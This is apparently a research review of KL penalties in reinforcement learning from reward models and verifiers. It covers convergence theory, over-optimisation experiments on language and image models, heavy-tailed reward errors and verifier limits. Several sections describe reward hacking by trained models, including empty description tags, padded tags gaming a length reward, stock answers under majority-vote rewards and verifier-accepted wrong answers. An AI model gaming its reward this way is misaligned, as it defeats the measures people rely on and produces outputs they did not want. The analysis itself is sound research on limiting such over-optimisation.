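Theorems about optimisation bound the number of training steps instead of the number of ratings. In *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) analyse a policy with a separate adjustable number for each action, trained with exact gradients. They add an entropy bonus with weight τ, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with β = τ and a uniform reference policy. Without the bonus, the gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps, and they prove that ordinary gradient steps cannot improve on this rate. With the bonus, the gap in the regularised objective shrinks geometrically, as exp(−ct) for some positive constant c.

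The two gaps are distances to different policies. In the two-response example, after 300 units of time the policy trained at β = 0.2 is within 0.0001 of its optimal probability, while the unpenalised policy is still 0.0055 short of always giving the better response. Yet the penalised policy gives the better response 60% of the time, compared with 99% for the unpenalised one.

The geometric rate also worsens quickly as the bonus weakens. In Mei and colleagues' proof, the rate depends on a lower bound on the probability of the policy's least likely action. For two actions and a uniform starting policy, this bound is about 6 × 10⁻⁴ at τ = 1 and 6 × 10⁻³⁰ at τ = 0.1. Real convergence is faster than these worst-case guarantees, but it also slows as τ falls, because a policy near a nearly deterministic optimum seldom takes the worse action, which makes the gradient tiny. For two actions whose rewards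 differ by 1, halving τ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the final approach to the optimum nearly 300 times slower under gradient flow.

Regularisation can still help a policy escape a bad start. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. Unregularised training first moves towards the second-best action and needs more than 7,000 steps to leave it. If the first two probabilities are swapped, the same training gets close to the optimum in 100 steps. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) notes that such delays can be exponentially long or worse when the best action starts with a probability near zero.

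An entropy bonus helps here by keeping every action's probability away from zero. Mei and colleagues therefore suggest training with the bonus at first and then switching it off, after which the reward approaches its maximum at the 1/t rate. A KL penalty against a pretrained model is less likely to help in this way, because it pulls the policy back towards the starting probabilities, including the low probability of the best response.

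### How far apart the two optima are

Let the best response have reward r_max and probability ρ* under the reference model. A policy that always gives this response has a KL divergence of log(1/ρ*), so its penalised objective is r_max − β · log(1/ρ*). The penalised optimum must do at least as well on that objective, and its reward is never lower than its objective. Its reward therefore satisfies

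r_max − E[r] ≤ β · log(1/ρ*)

If several responses are equally good, ρ* is their total probability. The bound is large when the best response is rare. If its reference probability is one in a million and β = 0.1, the bound is 1.4, which guarantees nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

A developer who wants this bound to be at most ε must choose β no larger than ε/log(1/ρ*). Substituting that value into 1/(βε) gives log(1/ρ*)/ε², so the fast rate disappears. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same argument for tasks with many steps. The number of samples needed is of order

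K · H³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of state–action pairs and H is the effective number of steps. Liu proves that no algorithm can do better over most of the range of ε. The formula gives a 1/ε rate only while ε is smaller than β.

The table shows the trade-off for a one-step problem with ε = 0.001. The numbers of ratings are orders of magnitude and leave out constants and problem size. The last column gives the largest shortfall across reward differences of up to 1, assuming there are two responses and the better one has a reference probability of 1%.

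| β | Ratings to come within 0.001 of the penalised optimum | Largest shortfall in reward at that optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0026 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000,000 | 0.00026 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Bringing the shortfall in reward below 0.001 requires a β below about 0.0004, where the penalty no longer saves any ratings.

At the other extreme, a very heavy penalty makes learning unnecessary. Liu proves that the reference policy's shortfall is at most H³/(8β). For a one-step problem with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1/(8β), or 0.0125 at β = 10. The reference policy is then almost optimal by the theorem's measure without any training, even if its reward is low.

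### Which cost developers complain about

The results on ratings and regret concern how much feedback a learner needs to estimate an unknown reward. Most language-model training runs fix the reward model or rule in advance, so scoring more of the policy's responses gives no new information about what people want. In Liu's work, the learner already knows the rewards and uses samples to learn how actions change the state of the environment. When a language model writes a single response, those changes are already known, because each action adds a token to the text.

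Mei and colleagues' result concerns the number of training steps needed to reach the regularised optimum, whereas the complaint that the penalty slows learning concerns reward per generated sample. Developers look at how far the proxy reward, or a benchmark score that stands in for the true reward, has risen after a given number of samples, and they do not subtract the KL penalty from either. So even if a theorem guarantees fast progress towards the regularised optimum, the reward or score that developers track can still rise slowly.

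Zhao and colleagues (2025) use their theory to explain why practical systems are efficient. They note that models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially with only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than traditional deep reinforcement learning needs. But what those models had already learned in pretraining could explain the difference by itself. Isolating the penalty's effect requires comparing runs that differ only in the penalty.

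Some recent theory does measure reward without the penalty. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) defines an "unregularized sub-optimality", because in many practical settings "we only care about the unregularized cost". The two measures can differ greatly. A policy that gives a tiny probability to a response the reference model never produces has an infinite KL penalty, though its average cost barely changes. But the definition compares the policy with the penalised optimum, so it leaves out how far that optimum falls short of the best policy without the penalty.

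The theorems on ratings also assume that the ratings equal the true reward plus random noise and that the true reward function is among the learner's candidates. Under these assumptions, errors in the estimated reward shrink as ratings accumulate. A reward model's systematic bias towards longer summaries would not shrink this way, so we cannot infer from these guarantees of fast learning how well the penalty prevents over-optimisation.

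## What do training runs with and without the penalty show?

The first careful comparison found that the penalty had little benefit over stopping training early. Later comparisons on image generators found a larger benefit, but training took longer. The results differ partly because some experimenters compared runs at the same distance from the reference model, while others compared them at the same proxy reward or number of training steps.

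### A gold reward model in place of people

Human ratings would have been too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured over-optimisation with a gold reward model. This was a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow written instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the response with the higher gold score, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the labels. They then trained policies with PPO on a proxy's score and recorded how the gold score changed as the policy moved away from its starting point. All but one set of runs had no KL penalty.

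Let d be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score R closely followed the curve

R(d) = d · ( α − β_RL · log d )

where α and β_RL are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the runs. (β_RL has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient β.) The starting policy's average score is set to zero, so R is the gain from training. The formula fails very close to the start, where it would make the slope infinite, but elsewhere it describes a rise, a peak and a decline.

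Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = exp(α/β_RL − 1). If u stands for d/d*, the formula becomes

R(d) / R(d*) = u · ( 1 − log u )

so the curve has the same shape whatever the constants, and only its width and height vary. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. That makes d roughly proportional to the number of steps, and u roughly the length of training as a multiple of the time to the peak.

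| Length of training, relative to the peak | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 0% |

By this estimate, a developer who stops halfway to the peak loses 15% of the available gain, and one who trains for twice as long as needed loses 39%. The proxy score doesn't show when to stop, because at large distances it kept rising roughly in proportion to d even after the gold score began to fall.

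Better reward models postponed the decline. α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β_RL shrank as the proxy grew, which makes the peak higher and moves it to a larger KL divergence. More training data for the proxy also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The size of the policy mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

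If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with both the gold score and the noise normally distributed, selecting outputs with higher proxy scores would always raise the gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, because the selection would be partly for noise. If the noise had the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would rise half as fast. The measured gold scores peaked and then fell, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the noise had some other distribution or that another kind of error was at work.

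They also tested best-of-n sampling, a method without training in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the fitted curve was d · (α − β_bon · d). They chose this form using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

### One frontier for every value of β

In the remaining runs, Gao and colleagues varied β while keeping the policy and the proxy at 1.2 billion parameters each. Runs with different penalties traced the same reward–KL frontier, so the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. The penalty just made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping". An unpenalised run passes through the same gold scores as it moves away from the reference model, so a developer who saved checkpoints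 and could measure the gold score would find one as good as any from the penalised runs.

At a given distance from the reference model, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones but no measurable gain in gold score, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. For this reason, the penalty was left out of all the other runs.

The theory predicts that a run with the penalty will have a higher proxy score at the same KL distance. The optimum of the penalised objective has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its KL distance. A policy with a higher proxy reward at that distance would incur the same penalty and so score higher on the penalised objective, which contradicts the definition of the optimum. The penalty therefore yields more proxy reward per nat, but this argument doesn't cover the true reward.

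In an idealised case, early stopping and the penalty also produce exactly the same policy. Suppose training starts from the reference model, and each round finds the policy that maximises the reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous round's policy, where η is a step size. By the formula for the penalised optimum, each round multiplies the probability of every output by exp(η · r), where r is the output's reward, and rescales. After k rounds the factor is exp(kη · r), so the policy is the penalised optimum for β = 1/(kη). For example, ten rounds with η = 0.5 and no penalty against the reference model lead to the same policy as training to convergence with β = 0.2.

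PPO's clipping roughly limits how far the policy can move in each round. Gao and colleagues point out that it acts as an implicit penalty on distance from a recent policy, which makes the distance from the starting policy grow much more slowly. They do not know why this indirect effect seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty.

Ordinary gradient steps raise the probability of common outputs faster than that of rare ones, so they do not follow the idealised path. Suppose that the reference model gives an unrewarded response 90% of the time, response A 8% of the time and response B 2% of the time, and that A and B both have a proxy reward of 1. Each response has its own adjustable logit, and training follows the exact gradient without a penalty. The table compares this policy, stopped at 0.56 nats from the reference model, with the penalised optimum at the same distance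 (β of about 0.44).

| Policy | Probability of A | Probability of B | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised, stopped early | 46.7% | 4.7% | 0.514 |
| Penalised optimum | 41.9% | 10.5% | 0.524 |

The penalised optimum keeps the reference odds of 4 to 1 between A and B, while the unpenalised run, stopped early, has shifted them to 10 to 1. If people want B and A exploits a flaw in the proxy, the penalty gives more than twice the true reward of early stopping. If A is the good response, early stopping gives the better policy. Which method works better therefore depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges and how the optimiser changes the policy, so a finding from one set of runs may not carry over to another.

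Gao and colleagues similarly warn that they mostly used default PPO settings and had seen some evidence that the penalty's effect "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters".

### Equal task scores, different pictures

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, reached the opposite conclusion with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. It is a flow matching model, a relative of diffusion models, and normally turns noise into a picture along a fixed path. Reinforcement learning needs random choices to compare, so to train the generator with GRPO, they added noise at each step without changing the distribution of pictures.

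The model was trained separately on three tasks. The first was GenEval, a benchmark of prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", where an object detector checks the number, colour and position of the objects. The second was text rendering, where the picture has to contain a given phrase and the reward falls with each wrong character. The third used PickScore, a model trained on human choices between pictures, as the reward. The penalty coefficient was 0.04 for the first two tasks and 0.01 for the third.

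To check for over-optimisation, they scored pictures generated from a separate set of varied prompts, using measures that were not part of the reward for GenEval or text rendering. The table includes three of these measures. Aesthetic estimates how attractive a picture is, DeQA detects distortions and damaged textures, and ImageReward predicts human preferences.

| Training | Task score | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward |
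|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.63 (GenEval), 0.59 (text), 21.72 (PickScore) | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, with penalty | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering, no penalty | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering, with penalty | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, with penalty | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

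On GenEval, the runs with and without the penalty both ended at 0.95, but the unpenalised model's pictures were much worse than the starting model's by every measure. The penalised model's pictures were about as clean as the starting model's and matched human preferences better. Text rendering shows the same pattern, less strongly. If the damage built up gradually, stopping the unpenalised run earlier could have preserved picture quality only by giving up some of the task score. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the penalty "is not empirically equivalent to early stopping".

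The strictest control would be the first unpenalised checkpoint to reach an accuracy of 0.95. Accuracy cannot rise much beyond that level, but an unpenalised model can keep drifting, so some of the damage may have come after accuracy levelled off. All of it is unlikely to have come then, given how far DeQA fell.

On the PickScore task, the models trained with and without the penalty scored almost the same on measures of quality. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because PickScore overlaps too much with those measures. The model trained with the penalty still produced varied pictures, while the one trained without it settled on one style and gave almost identical pictures for a given prompt across random seeds.

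The penalty slowed early training, and the penalised runs needed more training to match the unpenalised scores. Even with the penalty, the models still exploited the reward on some prompts.

### How much slower learning becomes

He et al. measured the delay on the same image generator. Their own method applies the penalty only to doubtful samples. As baselines, they trained with a uniform penalty and with no penalty for the same number of steps. Their GRPO runs in the next table omit the usual division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DiffusionNFT, a different algorithm, trains the generator without computing the probability of each denoising step. HPSv3 is another model of human preferences, and diversity is the average difference between images made from the same prompt.

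| Training | Steps | Task score | Aesthetic | ImageReward | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 5.07 | 0.83 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text rendering, β = 0 | 600 | 0.92 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text rendering, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval, β = 0 | 2,000 | 0.94 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval, β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
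| GenEval with DiffusionNFT, β = 0 | 400 | 0.94 | 4.23 | 0.62 | 5.66 | 11.78 |
| GenEval with DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 400 | 0.72 | 4.87 | 1.14 | 11.51 | 13.87 |
| GenEval with DiffusionNFT, β = 0.04 | 1,200 | 0.90 | 4.55 | 0.89 | 10.04 | 13.70 |

With GRPO, the penalised text-rendering run made 82% of the improvement that the unpenalised run made in the same 600 steps. The penalised GenEval run made 58% of the unpenalised run's improvement after 2,000 steps. The penalised models matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's quality scores and lost almost none of its diversity, while the unpenalised models got worse on nearly all of these measures. A step took about 49 seconds on eight GPUs, so 2,000 steps take roughly 27 hours, not counting any extra training to close the gap.

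A single score per run cannot show whether the penalty slowed the policy's learning or lowered the score it could eventually reach, but the DiffusionNFT runs include a later checkpoint. After 400 steps, the penalised model had made only 29% of the unpenalised model's improvement. After 1,200 steps it had made 87%, still short of the 0.94 that the unpenalised model reached in 400, so the penalty at this β slowed learning by a factor of more than three. Most of the gap at 400 steps was therefore due to slower learning. It is unclear whether the rest would have closed with more training.

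Between those two checkpoints, the penalised model's HPSv3 score fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and its ImageReward score from 1.14 to 0.89, while its task score rose by 0.18. So the penalty slowed over-optimisation but did not stop it, much as one would expect on the early-stopping view. Still, the penalised model at a task score of 0.90 produced better pictures than the unpenalised one at 0.94. Its HPSv3 score was 10.04 instead of 5.66, which is worth a loss of 0.04 in task score. Because these two models' task scores differ slightly, it is somewhat uncertain how much of the benefit early stopping could have matched.

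The penalty also protected some qualities better than others. The penalised model's aesthetic score fell below the starting model's, and its diversity fell by more than a third. Its text-rendering score, which was not part of the GenEval reward, fell from 0.58 to 0.51 by the later checkpoint, while the unpenalised model's rose to 0.68.

In the counting test by He and colleagues, accuracy improved less as β increased. All the runs lasted 2,000 steps. Accuracy within the training range of one to nine objects rose from 0.28 to 0.77 without a penalty, to 0.56 at β = 0.01 and to 0.41 at β = 0.04. The smaller penalty reduced the improvement by more than two fifths, and the larger one by nearly three quarters.

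The smaller penalty barely reduced accuracy for numbers outside the training range. At β = 0.01 the generator drew ten objects correctly 27% of the time, one percentage point less than without a penalty, and both generators drew eleven correctly 15% of the time. At β = 0.04 the rate for eleven fell to 7%, and the rate for ten fell even more sharply. Much of the extra accuracy the unpenalised model gained on one to nine objects seems not to reflect a more general ability to count.

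### When the penalty costs nothing or prevents collapse

In *dFlowGRPO*, Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found no visible slowdown from the penalty. They used the GenEval reward to train FUDOKI, a model that represents a picture as 576 tokens and revises them over several steps. The runs with β = 0 and β = 0.01 had similar learning curves, and both reached 0.93 after 3,300 training steps. The penalised model also scored higher on most of the measures that were not part of the reward.

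Wan and colleagues estimate the divergence from the average log-ratio per token instead of the sum over the whole image, so their penalty is hundreds of times weaker, relative to the reward, than it would be with the same β applied to the sum. Their printed formula also compares the policy with the recent copy that generated the samples instead of the reference model. This may be a notation error, but if the code did the same, the penalty would have limited each update and done little directly to prevent slow drift.

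The penalty also had less damage to prevent. The unpenalised model improved on the starting model in five of the six held-out measures and was only slightly worse on the sixth, the aesthetic score. By comparison, Stable Diffusion trained on the same benchmark without a penalty got worse on all five measures that Liu and colleagues used. The FUDOKI results come from single training runs because several would have cost too much. Re-evaluating a trained model with other random seeds changed its GenEval score by less than half a point.

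The penalty adds some computation even when it does not slow learning per step, because the reference model has to process every sample. In Wan and colleagues' runs, 100 updates took 2.02 hours with the penalty, about 6% longer than the 1.91 hours without it.

In another case, training collapsed easily without the penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, used GRPO to train models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as how many chairs there are or which object is closest to the stool. A program rewarded correct answers and, in some runs, responses that put the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The collapse at β = 0 was visible in the format reward, and a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.

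At β = 0.0001, a divergence of 100 nats adds a penalty of only 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the penalty can hardly have worked by discouraging divergence directly. One possible explanation is that when a bad update makes all the sampled answers fail, only the KL term in GRPO's loss still acts on the policy. With nothing opposing it, even a small β can then pull the policy back towards the reference model, which can produce acceptable answers. Liao and colleagues suggest only that the collapse may be due to the nature of their task, and note that others had advised dropping the penalty to improve performance.

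The penalty did not prevent reward hacking in these experiments. When the prompt required the model to describe what it saw before answering, some responses left the description tags empty. After Liao and colleagues added a reward for length, some responses contained extra tags instead of more reasoning. A coefficient large enough to stabilise training may therefore be far too small to restrain over-optimisation.

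### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what each comparison holds equal. Gao and colleagues compare gold scores at the same KL divergence and find no benefit from the penalty, while Liu and colleagues compare picture quality at the same task score and find a large one. Both findings can be true. In the PPO experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on divergence, and a penalised policy needed less divergence to reach a given proxy score. Once the gold score has peaked, less divergence means a higher gold score. So if a penalised and an unpenalised policy had the same proxy score and were both past the peak, the penalised one would have a higher gold score, even though the penalty had not changed the gold score at any given divergence.

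Early stopping would still beat both of those policies if only the gold score matters. In the image tasks, it is not clear what the corresponding peak would be, because the developers want both four giraffes when they ask for four and a clean picture. The rule measures the number of giraffes well and ignores the rest, whereas the proxies trained by Gao and colleagues were imperfect estimates of a single gold score. When a proxy reliably measures one part of the true reward, a developer wants to push it close to its maximum, and stopping early to protect the other parts defeats the purpose of training.

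A penalty suits this situation if the reference model already has the qualities that the reward leaves out. All pictures with the right number of giraffes earn the same reward, so the penalised optimum keeps their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model. Most of the reference model's pictures are clean, so most of the correct ones will be too. Without the penalty, sampling noise or changes to shared weights can shift those probabilities. An object detector may even give a higher score to a slightly unnatural picture in which the objects stand out. The penalty corrects this drift in style while accuracy keeps improving, which cannot be done by choosing when to stop training.

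The PickScore reward does not measure variety at all, and neither do the other measures of quality. Each scores one picture at a time, so none can detect that a generator is making the same picture again and again. A developer who watched only those scores would have seen no reason to stop the unpenalised PickScore run.

The strength of the penalty also varies much more than the published coefficients suggest. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 on GenEval with β = 0.04, whereas He and colleagues had reached only 0.81 after 2,000 steps with β = 0.01. One reason is that He and colleagues did not divide the rewards by their standard deviation, which made the penalty at least twice as heavy relative to the reward. If the rewards within a group of pictures have a standard deviation of only 0.1, a β of 0.01 without the division is as heavy as a β of 0.1 with it. Different lengths of training may also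 account for some of the difference. Only the lightest penalties in these studies caused no reported slowdown, and in the runs by He and colleagues the loss in counting accuracy grew with β.

### What early stopping requires

A developer who relies on early stopping has to recognise when the true reward peaks, but the proxy reward keeps rising past that point. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold reward model that defined the true reward. Most developers instead have to pay people to rate samples from many checkpoints or find a second automatic measure.

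Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026), in *iADD*, compared methods for training image generators to match their prompts. As the reward rose, the pictures from older methods such as DDPO became cartoonish and over-saturated. To make the comparison fair, they generated 1,080 pictures from 45 prompts at each checkpoint and measured the reward and the Inception Score, a common measure of diversity. For each method, they then chose the checkpoint with the best balance of the two. DDPO's reward at its chosen checkpoint was 0.342, up from 0.327 before training. The Inception Score is itself an imperfect proxy, and they also asked 40 people to choose among the methods' pictures.

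Choosing β also requires scores other than the reward. Liu and colleagues tuned theirs to keep the divergence small and nearly constant, but only those other scores showed that the result was good. The search also takes more compute, because one unpenalised run with saved checkpoints covers a range of distances, while each value of β needs its own, slower run. If all these runs have the same reward–KL frontier, as they did for Gao and colleagues, the extra ones give no better trade-off between reward and KL.

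Stopping at the right time matters less in a penalised run. According to the fitted curve, an unpenalised run that lasts twice as long as it should loses 39% of its gain, and one that lasts nearly three times as long loses all of it. If the penalty makes a run settle near the peak, the run can continue without much harm. A penalty too weak to hold the policy there only postpones the decline, as the falling quality scores in the longer DiffusionNFT run suggest, so the developer has to choose a stopping point as well as a β.

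Early stopping also applies to every prompt at once. A policy may already be exploiting the reward on some prompts when it has barely begun to learn others, so any single stopping time is too late for the first group or too early for the second. A uniform KL penalty does not fully solve this problem, because it penalises movement equally whether the reward gained is accurate or false. But it acts on each prompt separately, so it pulls the policy back strongly where it has moved far from the reference model and hardly restrains it where it has barely moved.

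## Why is distance from the reference model a poor guide to over-optimisation?

KL divergence measures how much a policy's output probabilities have changed from the reference model's, whether or not the change was an improvement. Suppose the reference model gives a sound answer half the time and a misleading answer otherwise. A policy that gives the sound answer 70% of the time is 0.082 nats from the reference, and so is one that gives the misleading answer 70% of the time. A developer can't tell from the KL alone which has happened. Gao and colleagues also caution against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised.

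### A large proxy gain for 0.08 nats

Suppose now that a reward model wrongly gives one worthless response a score of 1,000, while everything else scores close to zero. The reference model produces this response once in a million times. If training raises its probability to 0.01 and scales everything else down in proportion, the divergence is

0.01 · log( 0.01 / 0.000001 ) + 0.99 · log 0.99 ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

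The average proxy reward rises by about 10, while the penalty at β = 0.1 is only 0.008. The log-ratio for the worthless response is large, at 9.2, but that response makes up only 1% of the policy's outputs. The other 99% are as good as before, so the true reward barely changes.

The policy would not stop at 1% either. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the penalised objective gives the worthless response almost every time, because the penalty for doing so is only 0.1 · log(1,000,000), or about 1.4, while the reward is 1,000.

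### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) generalises this kind of example. It treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examines how quickly large values become rare among the reference model's outputs. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t, for example in proportion to 1/t². In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, this probability falls at least exponentially.

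If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. One such policy raises the probability of scoring above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. The table uses c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the old probability was 1/t² | KL if the old probability was exp(−t) |
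|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.082 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, more extreme outputs give the same gain for less and less divergence. With the exponential tail, the divergence stays near 10 nats because extreme outputs are much rarer. If the true reward is light-tailed, the small divergence in the heavy-tailed case means that the policy cannot have changed the true reward much, so nearly all of the proxy gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

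The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence both grow, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about controllers that hold the divergence at a target, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. A policy at its target distance can still raise the proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme, and can stay at that distance if its ordinary responses get worse. Kwa and colleagues expect the true reward to end up near its starting level, but they base this prediction on a toy model, not a proof.

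They also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the penalised optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. The result can fail if the error and the true reward are not independent. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of middling ones. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet a very high score almost always comes from a middling response with a large error, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the average true reward back to zero.

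### Are real reward errors heavy-tailed?

Reward scores do not appear to be heavy-tailed, at least in the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were both roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens could fit either a light or a heavy tail, but random tokens resemble a real reference model's output much less than the Llama texts do.

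Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce it (log-probability about −1,340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. With the same divergence, a policy could instead restrict itself to the top-scoring 1 in 600,000 of the chat model's own responses.

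This is evidence, but not proof, that these two models have no exploits a policy could reach while staying close to the reference model. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and light-tailed scores do not strictly imply light-tailed errors. A model with a limited input length has a finite set of possible scores, so their distribution cannot be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. The practical question is whether some scores are large enough, and common enough, to have the same effect as a heavy tail.

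Developers can also remove the tail by clipping the reward or using one that is always 0 or 1. Clipping works badly when the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses if its reward were capped.

The experiments by Gao and colleagues showed that policies over-optimise even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors of the reward models in those experiments depended on the true reward, so that responses with large positive errors tended to be bad. They conclude that KL regularisation alone cannot explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked as well as it has.

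### Changing the answer without changing the reasoning

An exploit can also incur only a small KL penalty because it changes few tokens. For example, stock answers can emerge when responses are rewarded for agreeing with the majority. *Don't Peek at the Answer* states in a lemma that optimisation favours concentrating the change on the final answer when the penalty is the k3 estimate summed over tokens.

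Suppose that better reasoning requires doubling the probability of 300 tokens. Each adds 0.19 to the KL divergence, for a total of 58, and at the paper's β of 0.005 the penalty is 0.29. Now suppose the model learns to give a one-token stock answer instead, and that token's probability rises from 0.001 to nearly 1. This adds 5.9 to the divergence, for a penalty of 0.03. Both changes can earn the full reward for agreement, but the penalty for the stock answer is about a tenth as large.

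The proof informally compares penalties, and it assumes that better reasoning requires changing many tokens. If changing one word early in a response is enough, the penalty for better reasoning is also small.

The training runs show the predicted collapse. With majority-vote rewards, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose, then fell sharply, while the number of different final answers per batch dropped. *Don't Peek at the Answer* found that models eventually gave the same answer to every question, even across batches. Once all the answers in a group agree, only the KL term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. But when a different answer reappears, the majority outvotes it, and the next update makes it less likely again.

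### What a penalty can guarantee about correctness

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove limits on what a penalty can do when an automatic verifier sometimes accepts wrong responses. They call an accepted wrong response a hack. Their first result is in the penalty's favour. If training starts at the reference model, with a probability p₀ that the verifier accepts a response, then throughout training

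KL ≤ ( 1 − p₀ ) / β

change in the probability of a hack ≤ √( KL / 2 )

The first bound holds because training never lowers the penalised objective, and the reward cannot rise above 1. The second is Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much the probability of any set of outputs can change. At 0.082 nats the limit is 20.3 percentage points, so the shift from 50% to 70% in the opening example is almost the largest possible.

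These bounds are useful only with a very heavy penalty. If the verifier accepts half the responses at the start, guaranteeing that the probability of a hack changes by at most 0.1 requires a β of 25, over 600 times the 0.04 that Flow-GRPO used for two of its tasks. A developer can put the measured divergence into the second bound instead, but above 2 nats that bound exceeds 1 and doesn't limit the change in probability. Ziegler and colleagues set targets above that threshold, at 6 and 10 nats.

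The bounds also don't determine the direction of the change. Moya and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on the verifier's information can guarantee that hacks become rarer without correct responses becoming rarer too. Their proof takes any labelling of the accepted responses as correct or wrong, then swaps all the labels. The verifier accepts the same responses as before, so the rewards, gradients, penalties and updates are identical. An update that makes hacks rarer under the first labelling therefore makes correct responses rarer under the second. More data from the same verifier cannot help, because it would be the same under both labellings. The proof also covers penalties on the size of the reward gradient and on changes in the relative probability of two accepted responses.

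The result assumes a fixed set of prompts and a fixed verifier that returns 0 or 1 and never rejects a correct response. The starting policy must produce both correct responses and hacks. Training follows the exact gradient in continuous time, without sampling noise, and the reference model is the same under every labelling of responses as correct or incorrect. Above all, the guarantee must hold under every labelling consistent with the verifier, including absurd ones in which sensible answers are counted as wrong and gibberish as right.

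Developers usually know enough to rule out the absurd labellings. They add a KL penalty because they believe the reference model's common outputs are mostly sound, and if they are right, the theorem doesn't contradict them. But then the protection comes from the quality of the reference model, which the KL figure does not measure.

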